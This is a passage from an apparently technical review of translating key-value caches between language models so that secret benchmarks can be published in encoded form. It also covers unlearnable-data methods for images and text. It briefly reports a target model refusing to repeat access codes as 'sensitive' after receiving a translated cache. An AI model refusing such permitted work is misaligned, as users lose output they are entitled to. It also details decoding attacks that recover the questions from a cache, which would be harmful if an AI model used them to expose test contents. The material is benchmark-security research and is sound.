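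Heo and colleagues measured retention, the target model's accuracy with a translated cache divided by its accuracy when it reads the text itself. They used GSM8K and four multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science), WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) and HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a passage).

| Source and target | Mean of five tests | Mean, adjusted for guessing | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K |
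|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14B to 32B | 97.6% | 96.3% | 97.6% | 95.0% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3, 8B to 32B | 87.5% | 80.7% | 95.2% | 88.5% | 68.8% |
| Ministral 3, 3B to 8B | 76.2% | 65.9% | 93.3% | 69.4% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 72.8% | 62.9% | 94.4% | 73.3% | 18.2% |
| Ministral 3, 3B to 14B | 44.2% | 14.7% | 68.0% | 32.0% | 3.2% |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | 41.6% | 11.1% | 58.7% | 32.7% | 1.6% |

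The adjustment matters because random guessing yields about 25% on a four-option test. A model that normally scores 80% would still "retain" 31% of that score after losing all information about the question, so the two MMLU figures near 32% mean the translation failed completely.

Retention varies most on GSM8K, where guessing doesn't help. The 70-billion-parameter Llama solved 14.8% of the problems with a cache translated from the 8-billion one. The larger model solves 81.1% when it reads the problems itself, and the smaller one solves 56.1% on its own. Heo and colleagues do not explain the gap between tests. One likely reason is that arithmetic requires exact numbers and several reasoning steps, any of which can go wrong, while HellaSwag only requires a preference among four endings. Al-Lawati and colleagues raise the possibility that errors could build up over long answers, but say that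 stitching caused only limited degradation.

These six pairs are also the easy case, because the source and target in each pair belong to the same family, share a tokenizer, and have the same number of key-value heads with the same dimensions.

This map has to be fitted on text, unlike the one Al-Lawati and colleagues recommend. An evaluator could use public passages instead of the benchmark's questions, so fitting the map would not expose the test. The evaluator does have to run the anchor on those passages, or pay somebody to, which is another reason a secret anchor would be inconvenient. The choice of text can affect accuracy. When Heo and colleagues fitted the best pair's map on programming exercises, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 75.5% on HellaSwag and from 69.0% to 62.3% on WinoGrande, but stayed the same on MMLU.

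### Fit and accuracy

How closely a map reproduces a target's vectors on public text is easy to check, but this fit is a poor predictor of how well the target will answer. The maps from the small Llama model to the large one and from the 3B Ministral to the 8B each explained 84% of the variance in keys, and both retained over 90% on HellaSwag. In the opposite direction, the Ministral pair still retained 93%, but the Llama pair retained only 37%. Across 12 combinations of pair and direction, the correlation between fit and HellaSwag retention was −0.20.

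An error's direction matters more than its size. Attention compares keys with the target model's queries, so an error in a key does harm only if it lies in a direction the queries use, where even a small error can send attention to the wrong token. Heo and colleagues got a better correlation, 0.57, by comparing attention's output under the original cache with its output under the translated one. They also replaced the linear map with a small neural network. This raised HellaSwag retention for the two failing Ministral pairs from 68.0% to 92.3% and from 58.7% to 95.5%, but slightly lowered it for the two pairs that already worked.

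*CacheBridge* (Qu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated these methods on five pairs from the same three families. Its results show that a translator can pass a check on one kind of question and still fail almost completely on another. For the failing Ministral pairs, the small neural network again did fairly well on HellaSwag, retaining 86% and 82%, but it retained only 3.7% and 8.5% on GSM8K.

CacheBridge itself aims at the output of attention directly. It starts from a slimmer ridge map, in which each target head draws on one head per source layer, and then corrects the map for values. With the key map fixed, the attention weights $A_q$ for a query $q$ don't change, so a correction $\Delta\Theta$ to the value map changes the output of attention linearly. Another regression can therefore find it:

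$$\min_{\Delta\Theta} \sum_q w_q \left\lVert A_q X \Delta\Theta - \left( O_q^{\text{ref}} - O_q^{\text{map}} \right) \right\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \Delta\Theta \rVert^2$$

Here $X$ contains the source's values, $O_q^{\text{ref}}$ is the attention output when the target has read the text, $O_q^{\text{map}}$ is the output with the translated cache, and $w_q$ gives each document equal weight. Qu and colleagues also limited the size of the correction. They fitted it on 96 questions about 24 documents from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, and left those documents out of the evaluation.

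The correction raised mean retention over 50 combinations of model pair and task from 72.26% to 99.94%. On GSM8K, the Llama pair went from 7.8% to 93.6%. The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain because the uncorrected version may have been tested on only 32 questions per task, where one answer changes the score by about three percentage points. The paper describes complete test sets, but all 35 accuracy scores it reports for that version are multiples of 1/32.

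Retention in those 50 combinations ranged from 83% to 175%. The high values come partly from weak baselines. Qwen3-32B scored only 45.3% on GSM8K when it read the text in this set-up, compared with 95.2% in tests by Heo and colleagues, so its 132% retention corresponds to an accuracy of about 60%. In a benchmark, a score above the baseline is as much an error as one below it, although a company trying to serve customers faster would welcome it.

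### Translating between families

Models in the same family split text into tokens the same way, so the third position in one model's cache corresponds to the same token as the third position in the other's. Models from different families often split text differently. If one model treats *Peru* as a single token and another splits it into *Per* and *u*, "Capital of Peru?" has four entries in one cache and five in the other, and there is no obvious way to pair the vectors for a regression.

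*KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes Mixture-of-Translators, a system that translates caches in both directions among Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and Qwen-3 models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. It trains several translation networks and a router that sets how much each one contributes for each token. Across the six cross-family directions, the target model kept 95.0% of its normal accuracy on average, but some losses were large. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, Llama's score dropped from 71.7% to 44.3% with a cache from Gemma. Scores for extracting answers from passages rose, averaging 120.6% of normal.

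However, this system can't read a CRD. It translates the cache for only some of the target's layers, then passes the text through the target again to build the rest, a step Lee and colleagues call replay. Replay needs the text, so an evaluator with only the published vectors could not do it. Some of the 95% presumably comes from the target processing the text.

Cache-to-Cache, which Fu and colleagues published in 2026, has the same limitation. According to Qu and colleagues, it merges the source's cache with one that the target has computed from the text itself. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite the method as evidence that translated caches can even improve performance, but such an improvement shows that the source's cache is useful in addition to the target's own, not that it can replace it. Lee and colleagues also tested a version that only projects the source's cache into the target's format.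 Its average accuracy in the six cross-family directions ranged from 12.0% to 50.0%, while the targets normally scored between 43.4% and 71.6%. These results deserve some caution because Cache-to-Cache is a rival to Lee and colleagues' own method, but they are the closest thing to a test of it under CRD conditions.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant cross-family result in *A Universal Context-Reuse Layer for Cross-Model KV Sharing*. In their tests, the target model starts writing from the translated cache without processing the full prompt. With a cache translated from Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.0% on multiple-choice questions, compared with 45.7% when it read the text. They trained their translator but do not explain how it lines up the two models' tokens.

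| Translator | What its makers used to fit it | Different families | Does the target also need the question's text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge map (Heo and colleagues) | 500 public passages | Not tested | No |
| CacheBridge (Qu and colleagues) | The same number of public passages, plus 96 questions on 24 documents | Not tested | No |
| Mixture-of-Translators (Lee and colleagues) | Gradient training on text read by both models | Yes | Yes |
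| Cache-to-Cache (Fu and colleagues) | Gradient training for each pair | Yes | Yes |
| Learned translator (Li and colleagues) | Gradient training on text | Yes | No |

None of the translators works from weights alone. Only the one by Li and colleagues works across model families without needing the text. Its accuracy figures come from multiple-choice questions, on which the other translators also did comparatively well.

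That 44.0% is also exactly what Llama scored by itself, so it is hard to tell which model's ability the test measured. A second experiment shows more clearly that the source's ability affects the result. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 27.6% of 116 long-document questions correctly when it read the documents itself, and 34.5%, or eight more questions, with a cache translated from the 7-billion-parameter version. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to information in the translated cache, since the small model's weights did not change. In a CRD, a strong anchor would do some of the reasoning for weak models, which would shrink the gap between their scores and those of strong models.

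### How translation can reverse a ranking

Translation can put models in the wrong order if it lowers some models' scores by a larger share than others'. If every model lost the same share, the scores would all be too low, but the order would still be right.

Take two hypothetical models. Model A answers 80% of the questions correctly in plaintext, and model B answers 78%. A keeps 97% of its accuracy after translation and B keeps all of it. Their scores on the CRD are then

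$$0.97 \times 80\% = 77.6\%, \qquad 1.00 \times 78\% = 78.0\%$$

and B appears to be the better model. In general, if the plaintext scores are $s_A > s_B$ and the retentions are $r_A$ and $r_B$, the order reverses whenever

$$\frac{r_A}{r_B} < \frac{s_B}{s_A}$$

Here the left side is 0.970 and the right side is 0.975. The two models' average retention is 98.5%, higher than any pair's average on Heo and colleagues' five main tests. Competing models are often only a point or two apart, so even a very good translator could reverse their order.

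Much larger reversals appear in the published data. Heo and colleagues translated caches from the 3-billion-parameter Ministral model to the 8B and 14B versions, much as a CRD with one anchor would require. The 14B model is better than the 8B on all five tests when both read the text, and worse on all five when both use the translated cache:

| Test | 8B, text | 14B, text | 8B, translated | 14B, translated |
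|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 59.8% | 66.3% | 54.2% | 28.9% |
| HellaSwag | 76.9% | 79.0% | 71.8% | 53.8% |
| WinoGrande | 67.0% | 69.8% | 61.2% | 51.6% |
| MMLU | 73.0% | 77.3% | 50.6% | 24.7% |
| GSM8K | 84.4% | 88.0% | 30.9% | 2.8% |

CacheBridge loses much less accuracy on average, but the problem remains. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, Llama-3.1-70B scored 77.2% and Qwen3-32B scored 66.7% when reading the text directly. When each model used a cache from a smaller member of its family, Llama scored about 66.0% and Qwen about 67.3%, calculated from the retention figures Qu and colleagues report. Llama therefore went from leading by more than ten points to trailing slightly. This comparison uses two anchors, which Al-Lawati and colleagues allow for.

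A single anchor can produce even more extreme differences. With Qwen3-14B as the source, CacheBridge retained 132% on GSM8K when the target was the 32B model and 0% when it was the 8B model. Averages hide these differences because gains for one model cancel out losses for another. A benchmark maker would do better to report retention for each target on each kind of task, and the lowest and highest values would matter more than the mean.

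### Correcting the scores

If evaluators knew each model's retention, they could divide its score by that number to correct for the loss. They can estimate retention by running the backtests Al-Lawati and colleagues recommend on old public benchmarks, but the old benchmark would have to resemble the new one closely. The Llama pair's 94% retention on HellaSwag would be useless for correcting scores on a new arithmetic test, where the true retention might be 18%.

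Division also magnifies noise, and no correction can recover information that the translation destroyed. On a 500-question test, a score of 14.8% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Dividing by a retention of 0.182 restores the average to about 81% but increases the standard error to almost 9 points.

Questions from the new benchmark itself would be better calibration data. If the curator disclosed a random sample for auditing, every evaluator could also use it to measure how translation changes the target's answers. However, a small sample would give an imprecise estimate. Suppose translation changes the result on 10% of questions, half for the better and half for the worse. With 200 sample questions, the estimated effect on a model's score would have a standard error of 2.2 points, which is more than the gap between many competing models. Reducing it to half a point would take about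 4,000 questions. The sample would also be in plaintext, so developers might train later models on it. That would raise those models' scores on the plaintext questions and bias the estimate of translation's effect.

Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest three other remedies. Temperature scaling flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities. It can't change the score on a multiple-choice test where the model picks the most likely letter, because that letter stays the same, but it could help when a model samples long answers. Distillation would train the translated cache to match the target's normal internal activity, and prompt tuning would add a learned prefix that offsets consistent distortions. CacheBridge's results suggest that this kind of correction can recover a lot.

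Both also give developers something to tune. The ridge map for the Llama pair has 3.36 billion parameters, and a developer who fits a translator this large for their own model could use thousands of questions similar to the test, which the translator might learn to solve. Even innocent choices can affect scores. Heo and colleagues estimated that using a benchmark to help choose the number of source layers raised the score on it by up to 2.5 points. To keep scores comparable, the curator or another neutral party would have to choose the fitting text, method and settings before anyone sees a result, and use them for every target. The benchmark should also come with a margin of error for translation, and models whose scores differ by less than that margin should count as tied.

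## Models whose memory of a prompt is not an ordinary cache

The CRD format assumes that a model stores one set of keys and values for every token in every layer, but many recent models don't. Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026), in *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, checked the configuration files of the most-downloaded open-weight families in November 2026. Within a year, every family except Meta's had stopped using an ordinary cache in its newest model, and the newest DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen models each combine two or three kinds of memory. Al-Lawati and colleagues exclude models that aren't Transformers and leave variations in attention to later work, so they don't explain what a benchmark maker should publish for such models.

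### What the newer models store

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores one compressed vector, the latent, for each token and layer. The model computes keys and values from it when it needs them. Leaving out a rescaling step:

$$c_t = h_t W_D, \qquad k_t = c_t W_{UK}, \qquad v_t = c_t W_{UV}$$

In the Kimi models that Kvedaras and Rasymas tested, the latent $c_t$ has 512 numbers and a separate position key has 64, so a publisher would release 576 numbers per token per layer. A token-by-token map still works, because each latent belongs to one token. It works best if the publisher saves the vectors before the model rescales and rotates them. When Kvedaras and Rasymas translated the rotated version for a model that doesn't rotate its keys, recall of a code hidden in 32,000 tokens fell from 95% to 25%. Recall was still 95% at 8,000 tokens, which is longer than almost any exam question.

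Sparse attention adds a small indexer key for each token or block of tokens, 128 numbers long in the models the study describes. The model compares each query with these keys, and its main attention then reads only the best matches, up to 2,048 tokens in DeepSeek-V3.2. A 75-token question is far below that limit, so the model reads all of it and the indexer makes no difference. But the answer counts towards the limit too, so after a few thousand tokens of reasoning the model can no longer read everything, and it could skip part of the question if the indexer keys were missing or wrong. The publisher would have to include these keys, or the evaluator would have to make the model always read the whole question. An evaluator can translate the keys token by token, or predict them if the anchor has none.

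Linear attention has no entries for individual tokens. Each head keeps one matrix $S$ of fixed size and updates it as it reads. In Gated DeltaNet, the version in recent Qwen models, the layer first fades the old matrix, then looks up what it holds under the new key and writes a correction:

$$\bar S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}, \qquad S_t = \bar S_t + \beta_t \left(v_t - \bar S_t k_t\right) k_t^\top$$

The layer computes the numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ from the current token. Suppose both are 1 and the matrix starts at zero. The first token has key $(1, 0)$ and value $(3, 4)$, and the second has key $(0, 1)$ and value $(5, 6)$. The matrix is then

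$$S_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 5 \\ 4 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying it by $(1, 0)$ gives back $(3, 4)$. If a third token had key $(1, 0)$ and value $(7, 8)$, it would overwrite the $(3, 4)$ in the first column. Real keys overlap, so the values blend. A token-by-token map can't be applied here because the matrix has no separate entry for each token. The publisher would release the final matrix of every head and the last few inputs to a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens.

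These matrices take up the same space for a ten-token question as for a long document. The 70 GB estimate for encoding MMLU with Qwen3.6-27B excludes them, although they are much larger than the part it includes. The table uses the sizes that Kvedaras and Rasymas give for similar models, with 75 tokens per question.

| Anchor | What it stores | Per token | Fixed amount per question | All of MMLU |
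|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Keys and values | 147,456 bytes | None | 155 GB |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | Latents | 31,104 bytes | None | 33 GB |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | Latents and recurrent states | 8,064 bytes | 44 MB | 625 GB |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Keys, values and recurrent states | 65,536 bytes | 155 MB | 2.2 TB |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Keys, values, indexer keys and recurrent states | 25,344 bytes | 116 MB | 1.7 TB |

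Storing the states with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers would nearly halve the last three totals, but in Kimi-Linear this rounding alone shifted the next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.045, compared with a total error of 0.082 for the best translation into the same model. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match.

DeepSeek's newer models are harder to fit into any of these formats. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a cache in which one entry covers several tokens, alongside an indexer and separate entries for the most recent tokens. With a million tokens of text, the cache is 10% of the size of DeepSeek-V3.2's in the larger model and 7% in the smaller one. A map from an ordinary cache to this one can't pair their entries one to one. Kvedaras and Rasymas did not test this format. They suggest mapping whole blocks and sending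 the token identities with them, which would mean publishing a benchmark's questions.

### Mamba and other models without attention

State-space models such as Mamba process text with a recurrent state alone. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, describe layers that update a state $s_t$ from each input $x_t$ and compute an output $y_t$ from it:

$$s_t = \bar A_t s_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t$$

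Mamba also has the difference between training and inference that Al-Lawati and colleagues rely on. In training, the software processes the whole sequence in parallel, while at inference the model reads one token at a time and needs only the latest state. A publisher could release the final state of every layer, and a copy of the same model could answer without the text. Mamba is excluded because the file format consists of keys and values. As with a CRD, a developer could also train a model on a file of final states.

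Translation is a bigger obstacle. A Transformer needs an entry for every token, and an evaluator can't simply read those entries out of a recurrent state that has mixed all the tokens together. To translate in the other direction, an evaluator could predict the inputs to each recurrent layer and run the layer over them. Kvedaras and Rasymas did this for linear attention but not for Mamba.

A pure state-space model would also make a poor anchor because its state can lose details that a stronger target would have used. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li et al., 2026) compared models with 1.5 billion parameters on texts of up to 2,000 tokens. On FDA, a test of extracting facts from documents, the Transformer scored 58.4%, Mamba-3 scored 23.4%, and a hybrid with one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers scored 65.9%. Lahoti and colleagues expect recurrent layers to appear mostly in such hybrids. The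 state would have less to store for short exam questions than for these documents.

A file with only final states might be harder to decode, since an attacker couldn't check guesses one token at a time. Luo and colleagues tested their attacks only on caches with an entry for every token. Hybrid models would not have this added difficulty for attackers, because their attention layers still store an entry for every token.

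### Results in both directions

Kvedaras and Rasymas began with linear maps like those for ordinary caches. They then trained the maps on chat conversations, leaving both models unchanged, until the target's predictions from the translated memory came close to its predictions after reading the text. The target processed the last marker of the prompt itself, so the translator did not have to supply a hidden state.

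They worked with two pairs of hybrid models in both directions and a third in one direction:

- Kimi-VL-A3B stores latents in all 27 layers. Kimi-Linear-48B has 7 layers with latents and 20 with recurrent states.
- Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B both have 16 attention layers and 48 recurrent ones, with states of the same shape.
- Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which received memory from Qwen3.8-27B, has 12 sparse-attention layers and 36 recurrent ones.

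The table shows the target's accuracy when it read the text and when it used translated memory. The ARC-Challenge test used 300 questions. In the recall test, each prompt contained a six-digit access code. This test used 100 prompts of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens for the first two pairs, and 112 prompts of up to 64,000 tokens for Flash-Next.

| Source and target | ARC, text | ARC, translated | Codes recalled, text | Codes recalled, translated | Token identities | Training runs |
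|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL to Kimi-Linear | 90.0% | 85.0% | 100% | 99% | Decoded from the cache | Three |
| Kimi-Linear to Kimi-VL | 88.3% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | Supplied | One |
| Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8 | 96.7% | 97.7% | 98% | 100% | Not used | Three |
| Qwen3.8 to Qwen3.5 | 97.3% | 96.0% | 100% | 94% | Not used | One |
| Qwen3.8 to Flash-Next | 98.0% | 95.0% | 91% | 84% | Supplied | One |

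For the two reverse directions, Kvedaras and Rasymas also trained with three random seeds but tested those versions only on smaller subsets.

The column on token identities matters for a CRD because its evaluator isn't supposed to know them. Among these hybrids, only the two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models managed without token identities, and they are successive generations with identical layouts. Their translator copied each recurrent matrix $S$ and corrected it with two fitted matrices, $A$ and $B$, to give $\hat S = A S B$. Kimi-VL also did well with memory from Kimi-Linear, but that translator received the full list of tokens. An evaluator with that list could give the model the question as text.

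Kvedaras and Rasymas say a translation reaches native quality if the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero. This is a loose standard for a benchmark. The translation from Kimi-Linear to Kimi-VL met it despite a 3.3-point drop on ARC, because the interval ran from a 7.7-point loss to a 1.0-point gain.

In the opposite direction, with memory translated from Kimi-VL to Kimi-Linear, Kimi-Linear solved 82.0% of GSM8K problems from the translated memory and 89.5% from text, in a single training run. Kimi-VL solved 80.0% by itself. If Kimi-VL were the anchor of an arithmetic benchmark, Kimi-Linear's score would mostly reflect what Kimi-VL can do.

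A publisher can't save space by leaving out the recurrent states. When Kvedaras and Rasymas translated the attention layers but left the states empty, Qwen3.8 responded to 237 of 300 reading-comprehension questions by starting a new system message instead of answering. Villani (2026), in *LatentPort*, found the same dependence when transferring memory from a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters to one with 9 billion. The test was how well the larger model predicted the continuation of 64 books. Its average loss per token was 2.16 after reading the preceding text and 3.25 without it. Translated keys and values alone reduced the loss only to 3.12. With the smaller model's states copied over unchanged, the loss was 2.29, lower than with the learned maps Villani tried for the states. In a second experiment, on web pages, a small trained correction brought the loss to within 0.076 of normal,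 missing Villani's target of 0.05. Villani tested only one pair of models, in one direction, and did not have the model answer questions.

Copying works only between closely matched models. Copied states made Flash-Next's predictions much worse, with a KL divergence of 3.90, so Kvedaras and Rasymas had to train a map for them. Predicting the indexer keys had less effect. When Flash-Next used its own cache with only the indexer keys predicted, it gave the same result as with its own keys on 91 of 92 recall prompts.

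Translated states can also carry over the source model's habits. With memory from Qwen3.8, Qwen3.5 refused to give 6 of the 100 access codes, calling them sensitive. When the models read the text themselves, Qwen3.5 never refused and Qwen3.8 refused twice. Neither the KL divergence nor the accuracy on other tests revealed the problem. In a safety benchmark, the source model's refusals could therefore count towards the target model's score.

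All the pairs share a tokenizer, unlike the models that Lee and colleagues tested with ordinary caches.

### Exact recall and the identity of tokens

The translation from Kimi-VL to Kimi-Linear at first failed at exact recall. Kimi-Linear reproduced only 9 of 100 access codes, and none of 12 in prompts of 64,000 tokens. It got about 60% of the digits right at every prompt length, so it had found the right passage but couldn't copy the code exactly.

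Kvedaras and Rasymas solved this by recovering the tokens from Kimi-VL's cache. The latent in the first layer depends only on the token at that position, because no attention has happened yet. They ran all 163,840 vocabulary entries through this layer and saved the results as a codebook, then identified each token by finding the entry closest to its cached latent. They added Kimi-Linear's own starting vector for that token to the input of every map. Recall rose to 99 out of 100, and to 10 out of 12 at 64,000 tokens. Supplying the tokens directly gave 99 out of 100 and 12 out of 12. Average recall at up to 32,000 tokens was 99.7% across three training runs, so the gain did not depend on one random seed.

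This codebook can decode the questions in a secret benchmark. Such a lookup already seemed possible for the value vectors of ordinary caches, based on the attention equations, and researchers have built and tested this version. It takes 5.3 milliseconds per 1,000 tokens on their hardware, so decoding an MMLU-sized release would take about six seconds. An evaluator who used this method to get accurate scores would also recover the full text of the test.

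Leaving out the first layer would not protect the text. A simple linear decoder still identified 97.5% and 93.4% of tokens from the next two layers of Kimi-VL. Across all cached layers of all models tested, it identified at least 20% of tokens per layer, and typically 50% to 80%. Kvedaras and Rasymas conclude that a stored cache needs the same protection as the prompt.

The curator could translate the questions privately, using the token identities, and publish only the result for each target. That would require a separate release for every new model, which Al-Lawati and colleagues consider infeasible. The published entries would still reveal many tokens.

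Not every translator in the experiment needed token identities. Two ordinary Qwen3 models recalled every code without them in prompts of up to 8,000 tokens, and the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 pair did so in prompts of up to 128,000. The other pairs don't show whether the identities were necessary, because Kvedaras and Rasymas supplied them from the start. The identities barely improved the fit of the linear maps from Kimi-Linear to Kimi-VL, raising the variance explained from 82.1% to 83.4%, but a good fit doesn't guarantee exact recall.

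Token identities also made almost no difference on ARC, where Kimi-Linear scored 84.7% without them and 85.0% with them. A multiple-choice test might therefore still work after a translation that garbles exact numbers.

It is also unclear why this pair needed the extra information. Kvedaras and Rasymas attribute the need to building recurrent states from compressed latents, but another of their experiments points to the attention layers. In the version without token identities, they replaced parts of the translated memory with Kimi-Linear's own. On a subset of 40 prompts, replacing a single attention layer raised recall from 13% to 100%, while replacing all 20 recurrent states gave 3%.

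None of this makes the successful Qwen pairs safer for a secret test, because a cache that lets the target reproduce the codes exactly gives an attacker the same information.

### How long an encoding would last

Cache formats have changed several times within two years. These dates and formats come from Kvedaras and Rasymas, except for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Family | Earlier model | Next step | Latest step |
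|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | GLM-4.7, December 2025: keys and values | GLM-5, February 2026: latents and indexer keys | GLM-5.3-Flash, August 2026: recurrent states added |
| Qwen | Qwen3, May 2025: keys and values | Qwen3-Next, September 2025: recurrent states added | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, August 2026: indexer keys added |
| DeepSeek | V3.2, December 2025: latents and indexer keys | V4, April 2026: entries covering several tokens | V4.1-Flash, September 2026: entries shared between layers |

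*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a main cache of 890 bytes per token, about a quarter the size of V4-Flash's and 1/437 the size of the first DeepSeek model's. To save more space, DeepSeek doesn't keep the separate entries for recent tokens on disk. The model rebuilds them by rereading the last stretch of text when it reloads a conversation. Kvedaras and Rasymas put this stretch at 128 tokens, longer than a typical exam question. A file in this format would therefore work only for someone who already had the question, so a publisher would have to save the recent entries as well.

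State formats also change within one line of models. Mamba-3 uses part of the previous token's input to update its state, which Mamba-2 did not do, and it no longer needs Mamba-2's short convolution. A publisher who switched from one to the other would have to save different data.

Al-Lawati and colleagues recommend choosing an anchor from a widely used family, but the family's next model may use a different cache format. A benchmark maker who chose GLM-4.7 in December 2025 would have needed a translation from ordinary keys and values to latents and indexer keys two months later. Evaluators would also have to keep the old anchor running to fit each new translator.

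It would be risky to update a benchmark by translating the old file into a new format, then translating the result for the next generation. Kvedaras and Rasymas tested repeated translation by having the two Kimi models take turns in a conversation and translating the whole history at every switch. By the fifth turn, only 26% of the answers contained the correct information, compared with 70% when the models reread the text. The Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 pair lost much less.

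Encoding the original questions again with each new anchor is safer, but the curator would then have to keep the plaintext secret for as long as the benchmark is in use. Older models would need retesting on each new encoding to make their scores comparable with those of newer models. Each release would also give attackers another encoded copy to work on, and decoding any one would expose the questions in all the others.

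## Changing the text so that training on it fails

Readable text works with every language model, regardless of how the model's cache is structured, and anyone can check whether a question is clear and its answer correct. Some researchers have therefore tried to alter the data itself so that people can still use it but a model trained on it learns nothing useful. They began with photographs, and the method is much harder to apply to text.

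### Noise that leaves nothing to learn

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, wanted people to be able to post photos online without helping companies train face recognition systems. Their method adds faint noise to each image before publication. A model learns from an image through the error it makes on it, so they look for noise that makes this error as small as possible. For an image $x$ with label $y$, a model $f$ with weights $\theta$, and noise $\delta$, they solve

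$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y\big) \right]$$

The software alternates between the two minimizations. It trains the model for a few steps, then nudges every pixel in the direction that lowers the loss and cuts back any change larger than $\epsilon$. It stops when the model makes almost no errors.

The noise added to the images is enough to predict their labels. A new model that trains on these images learns the noise pattern quickly and its loss drops to nearly zero, which also shrinks the gradients it needs to learn what a bird looks like. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a standard network's accuracy on clean test images fell from about 95% to 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing. The noise changed no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

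A trainer can undo much of this protection. Huang and colleagues found that adversarial training, which alters each training image to make it harder to classify, brought accuracy back to 79%. In response, *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduced noise that minimizes the loss after such changes.

Pre-training also weakens the protection. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. After further training on CIFAR-10 images with Huang's noise, it reached 61.8% accuracy, compared with 84.1% after training on clean images. Their own method, which ties the noise to wrong labels, held the same network to 14.4%. This matters for language models because anyone who fine-tunes one on a test starts with a pre-trained model.

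Researchers disagree about what happens when only some of the images are noisy. When Huang and colleagues protected 80% of the training images, the network reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 84.3% when it trained on the clean 20% alone, so the protected images added little. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, write that unlearnability disappears in such mixtures. They propose raising the Bayes error instead, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier. Doing this to a test question would be a defect because it would make the correct answer less clear.

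### From pixels to words

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values, and software can shift each of them by an amount too small to see. Text is discrete, so words can't be changed by such small amounts. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) names this as a special difficulty, and Al-Lawati and colleagues gave it as one reason for turning to cached states.

Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Make Text Unlearnable*, adapted the method by replacing one word in each text. They estimated which replacement $s$ for a word $w$ would lower the loss most:

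$$s^* = \arg\min_{s} \; e_s^\top \nabla_{e_w} \mathcal{L}(x, y)$$

Here $e_s$ and $e_w$ are the starting vectors of the two words. For short film reviews, the researchers allowed only replacements whose vector was similar to the original word's, but this did not always preserve the meaning. In one review, "humor and lightness" became "humor and commander-in-chief". With a stricter limit, the software replaced "charming" with "lovely" instead of "award-winning", but such mild changes rarely made the text unlearnable.

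In the successful replacements, a handful of words marked each label, so Li, Liu and Gao could skip the search and put an exclamation mark after every positive review and an at sign after every negative one. BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, stopped learning from the marked reviews after about 250 training steps. In another experiment, they put a marker only in news articles labelled "World". BERT then recognized 1.5% of clean World articles and 93% of the others.

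One search-and-replace command would remove these markers. The markers would also ruin some tests, such as reading comprehension, where the method puts a symbol next to the answer in the passage. A model that has learned what the symbol means only has to find it.

RegText, the method in Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024), *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, inserts rare words that are strongly associated with one label. It ranks each word $w$ for label $y$ by

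$$\log_2 \frac{p(w, y)^3}{p(w)\,p(y)} - 2 \log_2 (1 + F_w)$$

where $p$ is how often the word and the label occur, separately or together, and $F_w$ is the word's count in the dataset. The first term favours words that go with the label, and the second removes common ones such as "good". What remains might be a director's name that happens to appear in favourable reviews.

GPT-4o-mini classified 91.6% of IMDb film reviews correctly without training, 97.8% after training on the original reviews, and 87.5% after training on the altered ones. The protection was much weaker for Mistral-7B on a mixed set of classification tasks, where training on altered text raised its score from 15.4% to 57.9%, compared with 66.1% for clean text. Replacing words with synonyms and adding spelling mistakes to the altered text partly removed the protection. On the same tasks, Llama-3.1-8B gained 12.5 points from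 altered text, 18.5 from altered text treated this way, and 29.4 from clean text.

RegText needs a small set of labels to attach its words to. The symbols that Li, Liu and Gao used need either such a set or a passage that contains the answer. A benchmark of arithmetic problems usually has neither, because almost every problem has a different answer and the model has to calculate it.

### Methods for large language models

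Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TextCloak*, trained a language model to rewrite questions while leaving the answers and answer options unchanged. For every batch of questions, the rewriter produces four versions. The software fine-tunes a copy of Qwen3-8B on each version for one step and measures its error on clean questions. The reward is

$$r = S_{\text{deg}} + \min(0,\, S_{\text{sem}} - 0.9) + \min(0,\, S_{\text{nat}} - 0.9)$$

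$S_{\text{deg}}$ is the rise in error compared with training on the original questions. $S_{\text{sem}}$ measures similarity in meaning and $S_{\text{nat}}$ measures fluency, and the rewriter loses reward only when either falls below 0.9. TextCloak rewards poor generalization directly, whereas Huang's noise makes the training error small, which is expected to lead to poor generalization.

The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy on clean held-out questions. The HumanEval test had only 32 problems.

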